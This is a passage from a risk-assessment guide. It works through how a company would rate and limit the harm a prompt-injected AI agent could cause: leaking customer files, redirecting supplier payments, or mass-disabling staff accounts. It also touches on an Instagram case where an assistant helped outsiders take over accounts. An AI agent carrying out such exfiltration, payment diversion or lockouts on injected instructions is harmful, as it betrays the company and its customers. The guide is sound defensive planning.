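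Companies can prepare for lockouts with emergency accounts, which have full administrative rights but normally stay unused. Microsoft advises Entra customers to keep at least two that are not tied to any individual and that use a different login method from other administrator accounts. An emergency account that depends on the same phone system or single sign-on service as the other accounts may fail when they do.

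No agent should be able to change these accounts. If a support agent can reset any password in the company, an attacker who controls it may be able to disable the emergency accounts along with the ordinary ones. The company also needs an alert whenever someone uses an emergency account, since its powers make it a valuable target. The company should also try logging in to each one from time to time, because a forgotten password or an expired security key is easy to miss on an account nobody uses.

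### How the rating methods treat lockouts

The rating methods all recognise lockouts as harmful, but most of them ignore how many people lose access or for how long.

| Method | How it treats a lockout | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A High or Low loss of availability in the affected system | The number of customers affected and the cost |
| AIVSS | The CVSS score, plus an amount for the agent's general capabilities | How much harm one narrow tool, such as password reset, can do |
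| Nassi and colleagues' attack scores | The takeover of one account is already critical | Any difference between one account and thousands |
| OpenAI's reach ratings | The largest lockout the agent can cause before another decision | A scale for comparing it with a leak |
| The agencies' low-risk rule | Account recovery would almost certainly be too sensitive for an agent | A ranking of the agents that remain |

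CVSS has an optional label for whether a system recovers automatically, needs someone to restore it or cannot recover. The label would distinguish a sign-in lock that expires from a deleted account, but it does not change the score.

In the Instagram case, nobody could have scored the flaw before it was found, and Meta found it only after the takeovers. An assessment of the assistant's reach could have identified the danger at launch, because the assistant could help someone into an account without anyone else's approval. But an assessor who believed the email check worked would have counted it as an enforced control and given the assistant a much smaller blast radius. Requesting a reset link for a test account with the wrong email address would have revealed the mistake.

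Reach ratings can also miss lockouts that others impose. An agent that only sends marketing emails has no power over accounts, so an assessor might rate its maximum completed effect as an embarrassing message. But if its messages lead the provider to suspend the company's entire email service, every employee is locked out of email. Assessors should therefore ask how providers and security systems would react to what an agent does.

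A company can cover most of these gaps by recording, for each possible lockout, how many hours it expects to be without access and whether an outsider would control the accounts. If no outsider would, the company can compare the cost of the lost hours with the cost of a leak. A lockout that gives an outsider control is also a potential leak of everything in the account, so it should rank at least as high as that leak would on its own.

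### Loss of access under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also counts the loss of personal data, not only leaks, as a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that this includes losing access to the data, even temporarily, except during planned maintenance.

Whether the company has to notify the regulator depends on the risk to people, as it does for a leak. According to the Board's guidelines, a hospital that cannot open critical patient records, even for a short time, may have to cancel operations, which could put patients at risk. In the guidelines' other example, a media company cannot send its newsletter for several hours, which probably poses no risk to people. The company must still keep an internal record of any breach it does not report.

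The lockouts that meet this test may not be the ones that cost the company most. A lockout that wastes $750,000 of employees' time may not need reporting if customers notice nothing and their data stays safe. A much cheaper lockout may need reporting if it stops 50 patients from getting their prescriptions. An account takeover is more likely to require notification than a simple lockout, because the company also has to consider what the outsider could read.

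Not every lockout is a data breach. If one employee cannot log in but colleagues can still open the same customer files, the company has arguably not lost access to any customer's data. The case for calling a lockout a breach is stronger when a customer cannot get into their own account, particularly if it holds something they need that day.

The American notices about Instagram contain much less about lost access. Meta's letter to Nebraska lists the types of information that outsiders might have seen, but not how long owners were unable to use their accounts. Maine's listing has a field for the information acquired but none for the length of a lockout. A company that uses such notices to estimate the cost of a takeover can find the number of people and the data at risk, but must estimate the lost time itself.

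## One company's assessment worked through

A fictional wholesaler sells kitchen equipment to restaurants and employs 400 people. Its agent answers customers, updates records and handles routine IT requests. It can read and send email, read and write customer records and chat messages, read files, and reset or disable staff accounts. The customer database also holds suppliers' bank details. Twice a month, the finance system pays approved invoices to the account numbers in that database, and nobody checks those numbers again.

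All the numbers in this table are assumptions, and a real company would substitute its own.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $90 million |
| Customers whose files the agent can read | 5,000 |
| Investigators and lawyers after a leak | $150,000 |
| Notices and support after a leak | $10 per customer |
| Customers who leave after a leak | 3%, or 10% at worst |
| Future profit lost with each departing customer | $1,500 |
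| Total paid to suppliers in each payment run | $1.5 million |
| Largest payment to one supplier in a run | $150,000 |
| Accounts the help desk can restore | 30 an hour |
| Cost of an hour's lost work | $50 |
| Time to regain control if every administrator is locked out | Two working days (16 hours) |

The files contain names, addresses and orders, but no passwords or medical details. After a password reset, the identity system texts a temporary password to the employee's phone. The agent cannot see the text or change the phone number, so a reset can lock someone out but does not give an outsider access to the account. The wholesaler should test these restrictions, since the lack of a similar check allowed the Instagram takeovers.

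### What the agent can reach

The agent can read four services and act in four, three of which it can also read, so there are 13 paths (4 × 4 − 3) from one service to another.

| The agent reads | Outside text it may find there | Where it can then act | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages from anyone | Customer records, chat, staff accounts | 3 |
| Customer records | Notes that customers typed into an order form | Email, chat, staff accounts | 3 |
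| Chat | Messages from contractors in shared channels | Email, customer records, staff accounts | 3 |
| Files | Price lists and forms that suppliers and customers sent | Email, customer records, chat, staff accounts | 4 |

Every path can begin with text written by someone outside the company. The file store can contain such text because staff save documents that other people wrote. A reviewer might still have trusted the store because only staff can save to it.

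Four of the paths end in staff accounts, three in email, three in customer records and three in chat. These numbers don't include a route within the database, where a note that a customer typed into one record could lead the agent to change a supplier's record.

### What three events would cost

If the agent emails all 5,000 customers' files to an attacker, the wholesaler pays $150,000 for investigators and lawyers and $50,000 for notices and support. It also loses 3% of its customers, or 150, worth $225,000, which brings the total to $425,000. If 10% leave instead, the total is $950,000.

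The estimate is in line with insurance data. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), which analyses more than 10,000 claims, gives an average cost of $374,000 per incident at firms with revenue of $50 million to $300 million. Incidents involving personal data cost an average of $631,000, though that figure covers all firms with revenue below $2 billion.

The compromised agent replaces the bank account number of the company's largest supplier with a criminal's, and the next payment run sends $150,000 to the criminal. Criminals already divert payments this way by deceiving employees. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of cybercrime, recorded losses of $3 billion from business email compromise in 2025. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer, reports an average loss of $141,000 from fraudulent transfers.

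The worst case is much larger because the agent can edit every supplier's record. If it changed them all the night before a payment run, the wholesaler would lose $1.5 million, assuming suppliers complained before the next run.

If all 400 staff accounts are disabled and the wholesaler can restore 30 an hour, it loses about 2,667 hours of work (400² ÷ (2 × 30)). At $50 an hour, that costs about $133,000. The last person waits more than 13 hours.

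If the agent has also disabled the administrators' accounts, all 400 people first lose two working days. This adds 6,400 hours and $320,000, bringing the worst case to about $453,000.

Both lockout figures leave out lost sales, on the assumption that restaurants will wait a few days to order. For comparison, Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which covers about 38,000 paid insurance claims in the United States, puts the median loss from business interruption at about $90,000. The average in NetDiligence's data for firms below $2 billion is $1.2 million. A few firms with very large losses probably account for much of that gap, and a wholesaler whose customers bought elsewhere could become one of them.

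The worst cases are also the maximum completed effects, because no independent decision could stop the agent. The largest is $1.5 million for the bank details, followed by $950,000 for the customer files and $453,000 for the lockout.

### Attack scores with larger bands

All three losses would be critical on the scale that Nassi and colleagues designed for private users. Multiplying each dollar threshold by 100 gives more useful bands. The line between moderate and severe is then $100,000, close to the $96,000 that Verizon gives as the median cost of a claim at firms with revenue of $25 million to $250 million.

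| Impact | Money lost | Working time lost | People whose data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under $10,000 | Under 200 hours | Under 10 |
| Moderate | $10,000 to $100,000 | 200 to 2,000 hours | 10 to 99 |
| Severe | $100,000 to $1 million | 2,000 to 20,000 hours | 100 to 999 |
| Critical | $1 million or more | 20,000 hours or more | 1,000 or more |

The thresholds for working time are the dollar thresholds divided by $50. The thresholds for people are a matter of judgement, and a clinic should set them much lower. None of the three events threatens anyone's physical safety, so the wholesaler can leave out the safety scale.

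The attack score uses the typical version of each event rather than the worst. The leak is critical because it exposes 5,000 people. The changed bank details ($150,000) and the lockout (2,667 hours) are both severe.

For likelihood, the wholesaler scores six factors from 0 to 3, with more points for an easier attack.

| Factor | Customer files | Bank details | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
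| Expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advance knowledge | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Victim's part | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Likely | Very likely |
| Risk | Critical | High | Very High |

The victim's part scores 3 because the agent works through the inbox without anyone asking it to. Changing the bank details scores only 1 for preparation, assuming a criminal needs more than a week to arrange an account that can receive the money. The leak therefore ranks first, the lockout second and the bank details third.

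### Expected annual loss

Nobody publishes how often agents cause these events, so the wholesaler must start from insurance claims for incidents of every kind. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports Coalition's claims rates for 2025 as 0.42% for fraudulent transfers, 0.47% for business email compromise and 1.54% for all claims.

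The first rate applies to the bank details. The second is the closest match for the leak, because an intruder in a mailbox can read its contents. For the lockout, the wholesaler can combine two sources. Verizon found losses from business interruption in about 10% of claims, and 10% of 1.54% is roughly 0.15%. The estimate is crude because the two sets of claims come from different groups of firms.

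These rates form the lower end of each range. The upper end is ten times higher, which is an assumption.

| Event | Typical loss | Chance per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer files | $425,000 | 0.47% to 4.7% | $2,000 to $20,000 |
| Bank details | $150,000 | 0.42% to 4.2% | $630 to $6,300 |
| Lockout | $133,000 | 0.15% to 1.5% | $200 to $2,000 |

The wholesaler could reasonably expect a rate above the lower end, because its revenue is just under $100 million and Coalition found that firms above that line claimed five times as often as smaller ones. Its agent also reads email from anyone and can act without approval. But the insurance rates include frauds and break-ins unrelated to agents, so the agent's share could be smaller than even the lower figure.

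The wholesaler should use average losses in this calculation, although medians describe a typical claim better. Multiplying the number of incidents by the average loss gives the total cost, while using the median usually gives too low a figure. In Verizon's data, half of all claims cost less than $83,000, but the average is more than $1 million because a few claims are very large.

For this reason, the $150,000 figure for bank details may be too low. If one fraud in ten took the whole payment run, the average loss would be $285,000 and the expected annual loss about $1,200 to $12,000, which is still less than for the leak. When low estimates are compared with low and high with high, the expected loss from bank fraud would exceed that from the leak only if about one fraud in four took the whole run.

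### Where the rankings differ

| Measure | First | Second | Third | Assumption behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack score | Customer files | Lockout | Bank details | A criminal needs more than a week to arrange a bank account |
| Maximum completed effect | Bank details | Customer files | Lockout | The agent can change every supplier's record before a payment run |
| Expected annual loss | Customer files | Bank details | Lockout | Mass lockouts are about a third as common as payment fraud |

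The bank details attack ranks first, second or third depending on the measure. Its last place in the attack ranking is the least convincing of the nine positions, because criminals who commit this fraud regularly may already have accounts ready. If a criminal could arrange an account in a few days, preparation would score 2 and the average would rise to 2.5. The attack would then be very likely and its risk Very High, the same as the lockout's.

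The ranking by maximum completed effect depends even more on the assumption that the agent can change more than one supplier's bank details between payment runs. If the database limited it to one supplier, the largest possible loss would fall from $1.5 million to $150,000, and the bank details would drop from first place to last. The wholesaler can check the assumption by trying to change two test records between runs.

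The ranking by expected loss is harder to check. The lockout would rank above the bank fraud if its annual chance were above 0.47% instead of 0.15% and the chance of bank fraud stayed at 0.42%. No published figure rules this out. An administrator's badly worded request could also make the agent disable everyone's accounts by mistake, and few such accidents would lead to an insurance claim.

### Why there is no flaw score

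The wholesaler cannot add a flaw score to the comparison because it has not found a flaw. OWASP's formula needs the CVSS score of a particular vulnerability, and in all three events the agent uses permissions that the wholesaler deliberately gave it. If an assessor entered 0 for the missing flaw, the result would be the same for all three events, since they involve the same agent.

If a supplier later announces a defect, for example in the email connector, the wholesaler can use its list of paths to identify which other systems the defect could harm.

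### Three changes

The wholesaler now makes three changes:

- The agent can no longer reset or disable the accounts of administrators, or of employees who approve its requests.
- It can reset or disable no more than 10 accounts an hour.
- An employee has to approve every outgoing file. New bank details take effect only after someone in finance has phoned the supplier to confirm them.

The list of paths helps the wholesaler find the gap in each change. An hourly limit works well on a weekday, when people complain as soon as they cannot log in. But at 10 accounts an hour, the agent could disable all the ordinary accounts in about 40 hours, well within the 62 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. The wholesaler therefore also makes the agent stop after 20 accounts until someone in IT has reviewed its work.

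The phone call has a similar weakness. If finance takes the supplier's number from the database, the agent could have changed that too. Finance should instead use the number in the signed contract, which is in the file store, where the agent has read-only access.

Requiring approval only for files leaves the largest gap, because customer details can also be sent in the text of an email. If 20 names and addresses fit into an ordinary email, 250 emails could carry all 5,000. The wholesaler therefore also requires approval for any message that contains more than one customer's details, and limits the agent to 200 messages a day. An outsider could then get the details of up to 200 customers in a day without approval. The new estimates assume that someone notices by the end of that day.

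### The second rating

The expected losses in this table also assume that approvers wrongly accept one malicious request in ten.

| Event | Attack score | Maximum completed effect | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer files | Critical, now Very High | $950,000, now $182,000 | $2,000 to $20,000, now $880 to $8,800 |
| Bank details | High, still High | $1.5 million, now a request awaiting approval | $630 to $6,300, now $63 to $630 |
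| Lockout | Very High, now Medium | $453,000, now $350 | $200 to $2,000, now under $6 |

The lockout now poses almost no financial risk, because twenty locked accounts take up about seven hours of work and administrators are available to restore them.

The leak is still expensive. The number of customers exposed in the worst case falls by 96%, from 5,000 to 200, but the cost falls by only 81%, because the estimate still includes the $150,000 for investigators and lawyers.

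The bank details are still rated High even though the agent can no longer redirect a payment by itself. The attack now depends on deceiving a careful employee, so the score for the victim's part falls from 3 to 0. The other five factors are unchanged, so the average falls only to 1.83, just above the 1.8 needed for "likely". The wholesaler should rely on the other two measures here, because the average gives too little weight to the one obstacle that matters.

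A request awaiting approval does no harm unless someone wrongly approves it. If finance approved a false change without phoning to check, the wholesaler could lose $150,000. It should therefore require a separate approval for each supplier, so that one careless decision cannot release the whole $1.5 million.

### Order of priority

The wholesaler should protect the bank details first. A loss of $1.5 million would be 1.7% of its revenue, and Verizon found that even the most extreme 2.5% of claims at firms of this size did not exceed 2% of revenue. The wholesaler may also never recover the money, since Help Net Security reports that Coalition recovered funds in only 32% of cases.

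The phone calls are also cheap. If suppliers change banks four times a month and each call takes 10 minutes, the wholesaler spends eight hours a year on them, or $400. The calls reduce the expected annual loss by between $570 and $5,700, so they save more than they cost even at the lower end. OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means having the finance system reject any account number that nobody has confirmed.

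Customer files come second. They rank first on two of the three original measures, and the wholesaler cannot undo a leak. But checking 30 items a day for approval, at two minutes each, would take employees an hour a day. That would cost $12,500 over 250 working days and reduce the expected annual loss by only $1,100 to $11,200.

On those figures alone, the approvals cost more than they save. But the calculation leaves out the harm to customers and is a poor guide to a rare loss of $950,000. The wholesaler should keep the approvals for now and look for a cheaper control that protects customers at least as well.

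Limiting the agent to 200 customer records a day in the database would probably be better. Software that searches outgoing messages for customer details can miss those that the model has reworded or encoded. If it missed them all, 200 messages could still carry 4,000 customers' details. A limit on reading would cap the number of customers exposed at 200 a day however the data left, provided it also covered the file store. Employees could then check a small sample of messages instead of every one.

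Lockouts come third because they are the easiest of the three to reverse and rank last on two of the original measures. The wholesaler should still not delay protecting the administrators and limiting resets, because someone in IT can probably change both settings in an afternoon and neither creates daily work.

With all three changes in place, the risk to customer data ranks first on every measure. The wholesaler should next spend money on limiting what the agent can read, even if its guesses about likelihood are wrong by a factor of ten.

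### When to assess the agent again

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, autonomy or access to data, or when the environment it runs in changes. The wholesaler should add to these triggers any events that would make its own assumptions wrong.

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The agent gains web access | The paths rise from 13 to 21, and data can leave without an email |
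| An update lets the agent write to the file store | The paths rise from 13 to 16, and the agent could alter the contracts that finance relies on for phone numbers |
| The wholesaler removes an approval or raises a limit | The maximum completed effect of each event |
| The supplier replaces the model or moves the agent to new servers | Whether every limit still works when tested |
| Payment runs or customer numbers grow by a quarter | The cost of each event and the impact bands |
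| The help desk loses staff | The cost of a lockout, which doubles if restorations fall to 15 an hour |
| An attack succeeds, or another firm reports one through the same connector | The chance of each event, and any path the list left out |

The wholesaler should separately test its assumption that approvers miss one malicious request in ten. Over a few months, it could send finance 20 harmless but false changes of bank details. If finance accepted five, the miss rate would look more like one in four, and the expected annual loss from bank fraud would rise to between $160 and $1,600. In that case, the wholesaler should fix the approval process before letting the agent do anything more with payments.
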